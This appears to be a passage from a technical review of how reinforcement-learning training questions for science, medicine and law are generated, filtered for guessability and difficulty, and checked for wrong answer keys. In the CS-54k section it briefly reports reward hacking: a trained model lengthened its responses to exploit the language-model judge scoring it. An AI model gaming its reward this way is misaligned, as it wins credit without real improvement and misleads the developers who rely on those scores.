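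DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote each remaining question-answer pair using the source text. It added missing context to the question, corrected the answer where it disagreed with the book, and filled in missing reasoning steps. In the last step, Llama-3.3-70B checked for contradictory answers, missing answers and references to things the reader can't see, such as "Fig. 4-16". This check used only the question and answer, so it could not catch a plausible answer that differed from the book. Only DeepSeek-V3 compared answers with the book, and it checked its own rewrites as it made them.

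The last filter deleted questions that closely matched published test questions. It removed a quarter of the medical questions, a sign of how much public documents and tests overlap.

### What the MegaScience experiments measured

Fan and colleagues tested the data with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the written solutions. They did not use reinforcement learning, but they suggest that the textbook answers could supply reliable rewards.

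MegaScience is a larger mixture of about 1.26 million questions. It combines all of TextbookReasoning with parts of two existing collections, NaturalReasoning, which draws on web pages, and Nemotron-Science, which includes many multiple-choice questions written by models. To decide how much of each to keep, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the full sets and on subsets chosen in three ways. The first method kept the questions that drew the longest responses from a larger model. The second scored 16 attempts at each question from 0 to 10 and dropped questions that averaged above 9 (too easy) or below 1 (possibly faulty). The third chose questions at random. The table gives average accuracy over 14 tests. The subsets in each row are the same size, between 39% and 46% of the full set.

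| Source | All questions (%) | Random (%) | Longest responses (%) | Middle difficulty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextbookReasoning | 58.33 | 56.18 | 56.18 | 56.68 |
| NaturalReasoning | 57.44 | 57.41 | 56.69 | 57.17 |
| Nemotron-Science | 56.15 | 56.04 | 56.39 | 57.40 |

Selecting by difficulty clearly helped only with Nemotron-Science. Because no subset of TextbookReasoning matched the whole, Fan and colleagues conclude that it contains few low-quality questions. But the whole set's size, more than twice as large, could explain the difference equally well. Their decision to keep every question also may not suit reinforcement learning. The difficulty rule dropped more than half of TextbookReasoning, and questions too easy to help under GRPO can still be useful for training by imitation.

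*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the MegaScience mixture more strongly, calling it unsuitable for direct use in this stage of training. The paper's examples of faults include the question "Change 1,929 meters to kilometers" and answer keys full of broken formatting. Two examples don't show how common such faults are, but a broken key matters more when a verifier has to compare answers with it.

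A second set of experiments removed steps from the pipeline. Without DeepSeek-V3's rewriting, average accuracy fell from 58.33% to 13.15%. Fan and colleagues take this as proof of how much rewriting matters, but 13% is lower than random guessing would score on most of the multiple-choice tests. The trained model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. The rewriting also put final answers in a standard format, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from making questions self-contained.

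The other changes had smaller effects. Leaving out the extra reasoning that DeepSeek-V3 added to bare answers lowered the score by one point. Using Llama-3.3-70B for the rewriting gave 55.50%, compared with 57.33% for DeepSeek-V3. (The paper lists 58.33%, but its subject averages work out to 57.33%.) Putting the likely test questions back raised the score by only 0.24 points.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.33% after fine-tuning on TextbookReasoning alone, slightly below the 58.80% of Qwen's own assistant version of the model. With the full MegaScience mixture, it scored 61.01%. Larger models benefited more. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion parameters, scored 73.86% after training on MegaScience, compared with 70.62% for Qwen's version, while the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 3 points lower than Qwen's version.

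### Harvesting questions from the web

Educational websites and question forums already contain questions with human-written answers. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from WebInstruct, a collection of about 5 million items from such sites. They went back to the original pages and dropped questions without a visible human answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, then picked out about a million with short answers that a verifier could check. Finally, they removed mathematics below university level and questions that a second Gemini model always or never solved, which left 230,000 questions in the final dataset, WebInstruct-verified.

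Unlike Fan and colleagues, they used the questions for reinforcement learning. Training with GRPO and a small trained verifier raised Qwen2.5-7B from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, and Qwen2.5-14B from 53.3% to 66.6%. These gains are large, but some of the improvement may come from the base models learning to finish an answer properly, which can add many points. Qwen's own assistant versions of the two models scored 57.0% and 62.7%.

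A second run, which used only the mathematics questions from the web set, provides a better test of the full set. Training on all subjects beat that run on MMLU-Pro by 2.0 points for the 7B model and 1.8 for the 14B model, and on SuperGPQA by 4.4 and 3.9 points. Adding other subjects therefore helped, but by much less than the headline figures.

The 7B model improved modestly on MMLU-Pro's law questions, from 25.5% to 32.1%, barely above the 31.3% scored by Qwen's assistant version. Its health score rose from 46.6% to 57.8%, compared with 55.4% for the assistant version.

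### Masking part of a text

Many textbook answers can't be shortened to a phrase. An answer in medicine or economics may run to several paragraphs, and a chemistry answer may be a series of equations. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) instead hides a few important steps of the answer and asks the model to choose the missing text from a list.

One example question is why ammonia turns a copper sulfate solution dark blue and forms a precipitate. The model gets the textbook's explanation with the first equation missing and has to pick that equation from several options. In the correct one, ammonia takes a hydrogen ion from water and leaves hydroxide, which then reacts with the copper. GPT-5 chose what to hide and wrote the wrong options, with instructions to match the length and style of the original.

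Lu and colleagues made more than 700,000 such questions, called GooseReason, from textbook answers in MegaScience, mathematics forum posts and programming problems. They also tried an open version of the mathematics questions, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to write the missing steps. It failed every attempt at over 83% of them, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning. When the questions were multiple choice with three options, most were too easy, since the model could eliminate wrong options by spotting flaws. With nine options, the model got over 70% of the questions right in some attempts and wrong in others, as GRPO needs.

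They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, first on ProRL, an existing set of 136,000 questions. When the model stopped improving, they continued training it on either the same data or a mixture that included GooseReason.

| Reinforcement learning data | GPQA Diamond (%) | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 333 steps | 64.39 | 71.65 | 53.46 |
| ProRL for another 156 steps | 62.87 | 70.36 | 53.89 |
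| GooseReason added, another 270 steps | 66.79 | 73.83 | 55.70 |

The second continuation ran for longer, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gives a cleaner one, since each of its continuations used 1,100 processor-hours. Its science score rose by 3.48 points with GooseReason and by 0.13 without it. Lu and colleagues argue that the skills carry over to other formats, because most of their tests aren't multiple choice. Their mathematics and programming tests do use other formats, but their only science test, GPQA Diamond, is multiple choice.

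The same method works on raw web pages if a model first extracts or summarizes a useful passage. Lu and colleagues made 180,000 cybersecurity questions this way. After 100 steps of training on them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on three security tests rose from 74.55% to 78.99%. Most of the increase came from one multiple-choice test, where its score rose by 10 points.

The answer key for a masked question is the sentence the author originally wrote, but another sentence might fit the gap just as well. In one cybersecurity example, the hidden sentence explains that an attacker can use filename collisions to stop someone creating a file. One of the distractors begins by calling such collisions a practical way to disrupt files, which also seems true. Lu and colleagues told GPT-5 to write incorrect options, but they describe no separate check that the options were incorrect.

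### Questions from research papers

In *CS-54k*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated questions from AI research papers. They started with about 66,000 papers from six conferences and kept the 14,474 with suitable open licences. They divided each paper's content into eight parts, such as motivation, methods and results. For each part, a model drafted questions, software retrieved relevant passages from the paper, and the model used those passages to write a specific question and answer. This produced about 600,000 question-answer pairs.

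DeepSeek-R1 reduced these to about 100,000 by judging whether each recorded answer was reasonable, without seeing the paper. Three other models then answered the remaining questions, and DeepSeek-R1 removed questions for which those answers were generic or unrelated to the recorded answer. Its instructions for this second filter were not to judge correctness, so neither filter checked the recorded answers against the papers.

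People made that check on a sample of 160 of the final 54,076 pairs. Two experts read each pair alongside its paper, and in 92.2% of their judgements the question was answerable and the answer correct. The rate was lowest for questions about experimental results, at 82.5%. This suggests that about one in six of those questions has a fault, but the sample included only 20 of them, so the true rate could be quite different.

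Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 50,000 of the questions, which raised its score on the other 4,050 from 35.78 to 43.11. GRPO then raised it to 50.97. Because the recorded answers are sentences, a language model judged the responses during GRPO. Late in training, the judge's scores rose while the responses became much longer, a sign that the model was exploiting the judge. Averaging the scores of two judges reduced the problem and raised the score on the 4,050 questions to 53.15.

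These gains are larger than those of the other routes, but the training and test questions came from the same papers. The model could have learned a paper's findings from a training question and used them to answer a test question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't measure performance on new papers.

### Case reports and court judgments

In medicine, *CasePlay* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from 4,281 case reports, which are published accounts of individual patients. One model, the proposer, reads a report and writes multiple-choice questions. Another, the reasoner, answers them without seeing it. The two take turns learning through GRPO, and the proposer earns most for questions that the reasoner gets right half the time:

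$$r = 1 - 2\,|\text{accuracy} - 0.5|$$

A question scores 1 if the reasoner answers it correctly in 4 of 8 attempts, 0.5 if it does so in 6, and 0 if it does so in none or all 8.

A flawed question can also earn the full reward, because two equally good options can split the reasoner's answers evenly. The researchers examined questions of this medium difficulty from SPICE, an earlier system of the same kind, and nearly a third scored poorly for construction or depth of reasoning. Training on a random selection raised average accuracy on seven medical and scientific tests from 63.1% to 63.5%, while training on the better questions raised it to 64.3%.

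CasePlay therefore adds a second reward, in which the reasoner rates how many clues a question combines, how much reasoning it needs and how plausible its distractors are. CasePlay also found that SPICE kept generating questions about the most prominent facts in each report. To prevent this, CasePlay first lists up to four points worth asking about, such as a change in symptoms or a response to treatment, and assigns each new question to one of them. Neither reward compares the recorded answer with the case report.

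Supervised fine-tuning raised the average score of the base model, Qwen3-8B, from 41.0% to 63.1%. Reinforcement learning with CasePlay then raised it to 66.2%, compared with 63.7% for SPICE and 65.0% for DARC, the best rival method. The largest gain, from 66.0% to 72.3%, was on LiveClin, a test that also consists of patient cases. Without the list of points to ask about, CasePlay averaged 64.9%.

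For Chinese law, *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from judgments, statutes, textbooks, commentaries and academic articles. It keeps only legal documents from the past five years and favours provisions still in force, because an answer taken from a repealed statute would now be wrong. A large Qwen3 model turns the articles, commentaries and textbooks into step-by-step explanations, since the originals often leave out part of the reasoning.

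The LegalOne models first train on about 100 billion tokens of legal and general text, then go through supervised fine-tuning and five stages of reinforcement learning that progress from memorizing law to reasoning with it. Li and colleagues report that the models beat much larger general ones on legal tasks. That comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three kinds of training, so it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning on questions from legal documents helps.

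### Three common faults

A generated question can agree with its source and still be bad. Questions generated from the barley passage could have any of the three faults below.

The first is an answer that depends on unstated context. Phrases such as "in this study" are easy to find, and Wang and colleagues' prompt forbids several of them. A missing condition is harder to notice. For example, the question "What effect does 5 mM calcium chloride have on the shoot mass of barley seedlings?" omits that the researchers added calcium only to salty solutions. The recorded answer would be "It increases it," but calcium might do nothing for seedlings grown without the salt. Someone checking the answer against the passage would probably approve it, because they can see the missing condition there. Having an expert answer the question without the passage is a better test.

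Other questions only test recall of a detail. "At what temperature did the researchers grow the barley seedlings?" has a short, correct answer, 22 °C, but a model that hasn't memorized the paper can only guess it, however well it reasons. CS-54k contains such questions, including one about which processor a research team used. Wang and colleagues count GPT-5's failure to answer it as a weakness, though declining is reasonable for someone who hasn't read the paper. Their expert check couldn't remove such questions because it tested only whether the paper supported the answer. The developer can instead ask for something that follows from the facts in the question, as in the finished barley question.

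The third fault is presenting a paper's tentative claim as fact. From the last sentence of the passage, a model might write "How does calcium protect barley seedlings from salt?" with the key "By limiting the entry of sodium into the roots." The researchers wrote only that it may do so, and said they had not measured it. Training on this question would penalize a model for answering that the mechanism is unknown. Shortening the answer makes this fault more likely, because words such as "may" are the first to be cut. To extract short answers, Fan and colleagues prompt for the "definitive conclusion", which suits a physics exercise better than a new finding. Asking what the researchers suggested would restore the doubt but make the question a test of recall again. It would be better to describe the experiment and ask what the researchers would need to measure to test the explanation. The answer,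 the amount of sodium in the roots, is still short enough to mark.

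## Selecting questions that can be marked and solved

A question can have a correct answer and still be useless for reinforcement learning. The verifier may mark answers unreliably, the model may guess the answer without working it out, or all the model's attempts may get the same score. Each of these problems needs its own filter. For example, a filter that only checks whether answers are easy to mark would keep true-or-false questions, which are easy to guess. A filter that only checks whether answers are hard to guess would keep "Advise this client whether to settle", which is very hard to mark.

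### Can the answer be marked?

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI company Reflection describes a 501-billion-parameter model, lists detailed rules for selecting questions. Reflection collected more than a million mathematics and science questions, then deleted those that asked for several answers at once, a proof or a written explanation, and those with symbolic answers that its software couldn't read. It also deleted questions on which its judge model sometimes gave different marks to the same answer. That check only requires marking the same answer repeatedly, so it would be easy to copy in medicine or law, where correct answers vary more in wording.

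*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a cruder rule to prepare questions for small reasoning models. It deleted any question containing a word from a list that included "How" and "Explain". This takes almost no effort, but taken literally the rule also deletes checkable questions such as "How many grams of salt does the solution contain?"

Some unmarkable questions need only small edits. Reflection found that when the answer key was 3.5 m/s, judges were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. A model could also get a different answer by using 9.81 m/s² for gravity instead of 9.8. Reflection rewrote such questions to state the units, the precision and any constants.

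It also turned requests for explanations on science forums into short-answer questions. "Derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" became a question asking for the moment of inertia of a disk of mass M and radius R. The new question is easy to mark, but the answer, ½MR², is in most mechanics textbooks, so a model can recite it without deriving it. Reflection has a separate rule against questions that can be answered with a memorized formula, which should exclude this one.

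Rewriting helps less when experts disagree on the answer. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes a 32-billion-parameter medical model, applied four filters before the part of training that used fixed rules. The first kept only tasks with a single definitive answer. A filter like this removes questions of judgment, such as whether to give the patient with a suspected lung clot a blood thinner before his scan. It also removes questions about prognosis, because one patient's survival can't show whether a doctor's estimate of the odds was reasonable.

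Questions that depend on the patient's preferences also have no single answer. An operation might let an 80-year-old woman walk again but carry a serious risk of death, and whether she should have it depends on how she weighs the two. In law, the filter removes questions on which courts disagree, although clients are especially likely to need a lawyer's advice on them.

### Can the answer be guessed?

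Moonshot deleted any general question that a model could guess correctly within eight attempts without reasoning. It reports in *Kimi k1.5* that this rule catches most questions with easily guessed answers. Muennighoff and colleagues adopted the same rule, using small models to make the guesses.

The rule also removes many open questions that have only a few plausible answers. If each of the eight guesses has a chance q of being right, the rule removes the question with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸, which is 22% when q is 3% and 57% when q is 10%.

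Reflection instead filters questions by their features, removing multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, questions whose wording lists a few candidate answers, and questions with few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix. It also removes questions whose answer is unusually common across the collection, such as 0, 1 or π.

These rules could distort a medical collection. Deleting the most frequent answers would delete the most frequent diseases. The eight-attempt rule would have a similar effect, because a model can often immediately name the disease in a typical case, such as the man with a lung clot after his knee replacement. The filter can't distinguish a model that guessed "pulmonary embolism" from one that recognized the pattern, as an experienced doctor would. The surviving cases would tend to be unusual, and a model trained on them might learn to suspect rare diseases too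 often.

Baichuan-M2's developers also removed tasks that a language model judged not to need reasoning. They had already assigned difficult knowledge questions to supervised fine-tuning, which they considered better at transferring knowledge. After this stage of reinforcement learning, the model improved clearly at diagnosing and planning treatment for complex cases, but less at answering medical knowledge questions.

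In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), a paper on reviving old multiple-choice tests, three models answered 3,972 four-option questions about long articles without seeing the articles. A guessing filter then removed every question that at least two of the models got right. It removed 49.7% of the questions, compared with 15.6% expected from random guessing, so many of the questions contained clues or asked about things the models already knew. The filter also missed some of these questions, since Qwen3-8B, which had no part in the filtering, scored 33% on the remaining questions without the articles, when random guessing would give 25%.

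### Can the model sometimes solve it?

GRPO learns from a question only if some rollouts in the group earn a higher reward than others. If a model's pass rate is p and its attempts are independent, the chance that all 8 rollouts get the same score is

$$P(\text{all alike}) = p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

The table gives this chance for 8 rollouts and for larger groups.

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
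|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With 8 rollouts per question, about two-thirds of the computing time spent on questions with a 5% pass rate is wasted. Larger groups of rollouts make hard questions more useful, but each question then takes more computing time. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes using 32 rollouts per question to train a medical model at Alibaba.

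Developers estimate the pass rate from a few attempts, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) gave their 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter medical models five attempts at each question and classed a question as difficult if all five failed. A model with a true pass rate of 10% on a question would fail all five attempts 59% of the time. But they trained with 16 rollouts per question, and at that pass rate the model would give both right and wrong answers 81% of the time.

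The models trained first on easier questions, then tried the whole collection again, including the difficult ones. A second round of training used every question that a model still failed five times, plus half as many questions that it could answer.

A pass rate also depends on the model, so Li, Yan and colleagues customized their filter for each model family (Llama or Qwen) and size (8 or 32 billion parameters). In *RLPR* (2025), the paper on using the model's own probabilities as a reward, filtering by accuracy could remove over 90% of the training prompts for Llama and Gemma models, so the researchers turned the filter off for those runs.

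Pass rates change during training too. The model could reliably solve about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of Beam's training and about 70% by the end. A filter applied once at the start would leave many questions that soon became too easy. Before each new pass through the data, the QuarkMed team removed the questions their model had mastered, which made training about 20% more efficient.

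### When a guess looks like a hard question

A model that can only guess at a four-option question has a 25% pass rate on it. According to the table, 90% of its groups of 8 rollouts contain both right and wrong answers. A difficulty filter can't distinguish this question from an open-ended question that the model really solves in a quarter of its attempts, so it keeps both.

When a model guesses the right letter on a multiple-choice question, training rewards the guess as if it were a real solution. The model still won't be able to work out the answer next time, although it may eventually memorize the letter.

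Selecting for hard questions can make this worse. *DEEPMED* (2026), a paper on a medical model that searches for information, describes a two-stage filter for exam questions such as those in MedQA. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model first tries each question four times without tools, and the filter drops any question it answers correctly more than twice. The model then tries the remaining questions four times with a simple search tool, and the filter keeps only those it answers correctly once or never.

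A four-option question that the model can only guess has a 70% chance of passing both stages. One that it solves half the time has a 21% chance, though it would be more useful for training. The filter makes more sense for a model that is learning to search, because a question it can only guess today may become solvable when it finds the right source, but the filter can't identify which questions those are.

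Requiring a pass rate well above chance would help screen out questions that the model can only guess at. If the filter required at least 8 correct answers in 16 attempts, a four-option multiple-choice question answered by guessing would pass about 3% of the time. But this would also remove most open questions with a true pass rate of 25%, so the threshold should depend on the question format.

Comparing two models is another way to catch guesses. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, did this to build Guru, a collection of 92,000 training questions in six fields. A weaker model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and a stronger one (a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3) each tried every question 16 times. Cheng and colleagues removed a question if:

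- the weaker model solved it at least 15 times;
- the stronger model never solved it;
- the weaker model did better than the stronger one.

They found that the last pattern often indicated a wrong answer key, and they suspect that the weaker model had memorized the error. For science questions, they also required the stronger model's pass rate to be at least 0.5 higher than the weaker one's. If both models can only guess, their pass rates will be about the same and the question will usually fail this test. Some questions with shortcuts may still pass, since a stronger model may also be better at using clues in the options. This mattered less in Guru because Cheng and colleagues had already removed the multiple-choice and yes-or-no science questions.

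The 0.5 rule also discards many good questions. Because pass rates lie between 0 and 1, a science question survives only if the weaker model solves it at most half the time and the stronger model at least half the time. A question with pass rates of 60% and 100% fails the test, even though 8 rollouts from the weaker model would include both right and wrong answers 98% of the time. The rule also removes a question that the weaker model never solves and the stronger one solves in 40% of attempts, and many of the hardest expert questions probably have similar pass rates. Reflection's rule is milder, removing only mathematics and science questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one.

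A model may learn nothing from a question even if its pass rate is ideal. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examines questions that a model sometimes answers correctly but fails to learn. The reasoning behind the correct answers was often poor and hardly improved during training, even as reasoning on other questions improved substantially. Reading a sample of the correct attempts could expose such questions before training.

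### What the filters remove

Developers rarely publish how many questions each rule removes, and no medical or legal training set appears to have a full count of removed questions by reason. Cheng and colleagues give totals for two stages. They started with the 232,000 questions in WebInstruct-verified, Ma and colleagues' web collection. They kept only university-level physics, chemistry and biology, and removed questions with guessable formats or extremely precise numerical answers, which left 31,700. The comparison of the two models then removed 89% of those, leaving 3,600. Guru kept 1.6% of its original science questions but about a third of its mathematics questions.

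*RLPR* started from the same web collection and kept 77,687 questions. It removed mathematics, history and school-level questions, had GPT-4.1-mini rate how much reasoning each remaining question needed, and kept those that scored 3 or 4 out of 4. Some of the difference comes from the subjects covered, since Guru kept only three sciences. But the size of a "high-quality" collection also depends heavily on the developer's filtering rules.

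*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) is one of the few papers to give counts by type of filter for questions of judgment, although its questions form a test, not a training set. Each question comes from a point in a long engineering or research task where the work could have gone in one of two directions, and a model has to pick the better one.

| Stage | Questions left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
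| Candidates found | 4,657 | – |
| Evidence for the answer is clean | 1,809 | 61% |
| Four judge models don't all pick the answer from the two options alone | 729 | 60% |
| All four pick the recorded answer after seeing the full record | 502 | 31% |

Four independent random guesses would all be right only 6% of the time, so removing 60% at the third stage suggests that the better option was often obvious without the context. The last stage removes every question where at least one judge disagrees with the recorded answer. Some of those answers may be wrong, but others may be difficult decisions on which good engineers would also disagree.

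A question that every model fails may have a wrong answer key, be ambiguous, or simply be hard. Suppose 50 of a collection's 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a strong model never matches the key on those 50 or on 95 of the others. Deleting every question the model never solves removes the 50 faulty questions, but also the 95 good ones, which are the hardest in the collection.

Reflection tries to separate these cases for its rewritten forum questions. A model attempts each question several times, the judge used in training marks the attempts, and a final review considers all of this together. If several attempts agree on an answer other than the key, the key is probably wrong. If a rejected answer is defensible under another reading, the question is ambiguous. If equivalent answers got different marks, the judge has made an error. If none of these applies, the question may just be difficult.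 Models do all of this work, so a mistake they share could still make a correct key look wrong.

Baichuan-M2's second filter is simpler and keeps only questions where advanced models' answers match the key. This removes many wrong keys, but it leaves few questions that those models can't already solve. That is acceptable for a 32-billion-parameter model with stronger models to learn from, but a company training the strongest model has no better one to use. The QuarkMed team instead had medical experts review and correct the answers where a strong model disagreed with the existing key. This costs more but can keep hard questions in the training set.

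Faulty questions do the most harm when training concentrates on questions the model gets wrong. Moonshot sampled questions in proportion to 1 − s, where s is the model's success rate on the question so far. A question with a wrong answer key that the model never matches would therefore come up ten times as often as one it solves 90% of the time.

Filtering can also change the mix of subjects. Reflection's final pool was 65% mathematics, 17% physics, 11% chemistry and 4% biology, with other sciences making up the rest. Simple wording rules may change the mix less. When Raman and colleagues removed MMLU questions containing phrases such as "which of the following", they saw no systematic loss of subjects that need reasoning.

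### Does filtering improve the training?

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports a direct test of filtering on medical data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three versions of the worked medical examples released by Chen and colleagues: the full set, one filtered by question difficulty, and one restricted to examples whose reasoning led to the correct answer.

| Training examples | MedQA (%) | PubMedQA (%) | Average of five tests (%) |
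|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.61 | 71.17 | 52.79 |
| Filtered by difficulty | 57.63 | 65.10 | 49.28 |
| Filtered by correctness | 63.34 | 71.03 | 52.62 |

Filtering by difficulty lowered accuracy on all five tests, while filtering by correctness hardly changed average accuracy. The researchers conclude that correct facts matter most in medicine. But the study used supervised training, in which a model can learn a fact from an easy example that would have no effect under GRPO.

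No published experiment appears to have trained the same model with reinforcement learning on a medical or legal collection both with all three filters and with none. Several medical experiments have varied question difficulty, though. Li, Yan and colleagues found that harder questions and more accurate answer keys each improved their model's diagnoses.

In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of question difficulty in more detail with Llama-3.1-8B. The model tried each multiple-choice question five times, and they sorted the questions by the number of correct answers. They used GRPO to train separate copies of the model on easy questions (4 or 5 correct), medium ones (2 or 3) and hard ones (0 or 1). Training on harder questions improved the score on MedXpertQA, the specialist test, but lowered scores on the other five medical tests.

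Lucky guesses may be part of the reason. A four-option question that the model can only guess has a 63% chance of ending up in the hard group, and most questions with wrong answer keys probably end up there too. The easier questions may also help the model keep its basic knowledge. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend a mixture of difficulty levels. *CAPO* (2025), which studies medical questions with images, also reports that mixing levels improved results on every test.

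Another of their experiments shows that a question's pass rate is not enough to judge its value for training. They took 1,200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, with 200 from each of the six difficulty levels, so all three sets had the same range of pass rates. The models trained on these sets averaged 58.96%, 57.41% and 55.71%, respectively, over six tests. Doubling the number of questions improved the results for MedQA and MedMCQA but not for PubMedQA.

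In the PubMedQA run, the share of questions that produced both right and wrong answers fell quickly, and the reward levelled off after about 20 steps, even though the questions had been balanced for difficulty. Liu, Wang and colleagues blame the quality of the questions, which software had generated from paper abstracts. The questions also had only two or three possible answers, which may have made it easy for the model to learn shortcuts.

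The closest test of filtered against unfiltered data in reinforcement learning is in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either all of Guru's mathematics questions or only those that passed the difficulty filter. Filtering raised scores on three mathematics tests by 2.8 to 6.3 points. But a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed two losses. The score was 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, and 3.0 points lower on one of two table-reading tests.

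## Finding and correcting wrong answer keys

The filters described so far delete many questions whose answer keys a model never matches, but they keep a question with a wrong key if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Someone therefore has to check the keys themselves. Keys can be faulty in four ways, and each needs a different fix.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A script counted one part of a coma score twice | Correct the key |
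| Outdated | The key converts an opioid dose by a rule that US health officials have replaced | Update the key, or name the rule in the question |
| Ambiguous | The question asks for a risk score, but the notes cover several weeks and the score changed | Rewrite the question |
| Unanswerable | The question refers to a photograph that is missing | Delete the question, or make "unknown" the key |

Audits often add these faults together, so a set with a high "error rate" may contain few keys that are simply wrong.

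### How often exam keys are wrong

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) distinguished most of these faults. They gave twelve models 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a set of cases written for American licensing-exam preparation. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, then audited 612 of the answer keys. It chose its own answer before rating each key and did not see the twelve models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined the 136 keys Claude had flagged and upheld 125 of the flags.

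| Why the question was audited | Audited | Wrong | Outdated | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed it | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models got it right (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 flagged keys were wrong or outdated. The other 100 questions had a second defensible answer or some other flaw, so replacing the key would not fix them.

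These figures don't give an error rate for the four collections, because most of the 612 questions were ones models had found difficult. No clinician checked the flags, and the auditor could share misconceptions with the models that took the test. Still, the auditor did not always agree with them. On 94 questions, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. The audit found the key correct on 35 of these, so agreement among models is a good reason to check a key but not enough to replace it.

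Human experts have found a similar pattern. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, seventeen groups with domain experts reviewed 40 questions in shuffled order: the 20 that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly, and 20 that every model had answered correctly. The reviewers recommended revising 14 of the 20 hard questions and removing 2, often because of ambiguous phrasing, superlatives such as "least important", or several defensible answers. They also recommended revising 5 of the 20 questions that every model had answered correctly.

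Simple mistakes in official exam keys seem to be less common. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes 74 discrepancies between models' answers and the official ones. In 3 of them, the official answer conflicted with current medical knowledge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests statistical reasoning on four exams with 73 multiple-choice questions in total. The researchers checked by hand every question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other questions they checked were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

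A practising physician reviewed samples from four medical collections for *Medmarks* and found many questions that nobody could answer as written. One MedQA question asks what to do next for a man with chest pain and refers to an ECG that is missing. A MedMCQA question about the angle of a dental blade has only the letters A to D as its options. Another asks when "Blockers" are indicated, presumably meaning beta-blockers. The review doesn't give an error rate. These faults matter for training as well as testing, because *Medmarks* offers MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA as ready-made environments for reinforcement learning.

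Error rates can be much higher outside published exams. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of answering questions from hospital records, had its reference answers reviewed by an emergency physician who is also the paper's author. Of those he reviewed, he rated 44% fully correct, 19.5% in need of revision, and 29.5% outright wrong.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

Most published audits only count faults, but researchers have corrected the answer keys of one medical dataset, MedCalc-Bench, and trained on them. Each of its 11,100 questions gives notes about a patient and asks for a medical score or measurement. One such score, LACE, estimates the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital. Suppose a man with heart failure came in through the emergency department and stayed four days. The stay adds 4 points, the emergency admission 3, his other illnesses 2, and two recent emergency visits 2, so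 the answer is 11.

MedCalc-Bench used GPT-3.5 to match patients' notes with 55 such calculations, GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, and scripts to compute the results. Each stage produced errors. One question requires a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. In another, GPT-4 seems to have recorded a haemoglobin value as albumin, a different blood protein. The script that counted part of a coma score twice also comes from this collection.

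Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test questions in three stages:

1. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, checked each key along with the facts and formula behind it. At least four copies judged the key wrong in 279 cases (26.6%). A physician looked at seven of these and agreed each time.
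2. Five fresh copies worked out the answer from the notes without seeing the key, and could answer "unknown". They agreed on an answer for 887 questions. It differed from the key by more than 5% in 220 cases and was "unknown" in another 66, which makes 286 doubtful keys (27.3%).
3. Three physicians recomputed 50 of the most disputed answers, one physician per question, in most cases without seeing either version. The new answer matched the physician's in 37 cases and the original key in 10.

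The first two stages gave nearly the same rate, but they used the same model, so any consistent misreading would appear in both. The physicians' answers are stronger evidence. If the original keys were wrong for 80% of the 286 doubtful questions, as they were in the sample, about 22% of the test set would have a wrong key. That estimate may be too high, because the physicians saw the most disputed cases. But it also leaves out the 160 questions on which the copies of Gemini did not agree, and those probably include many wrong keys.

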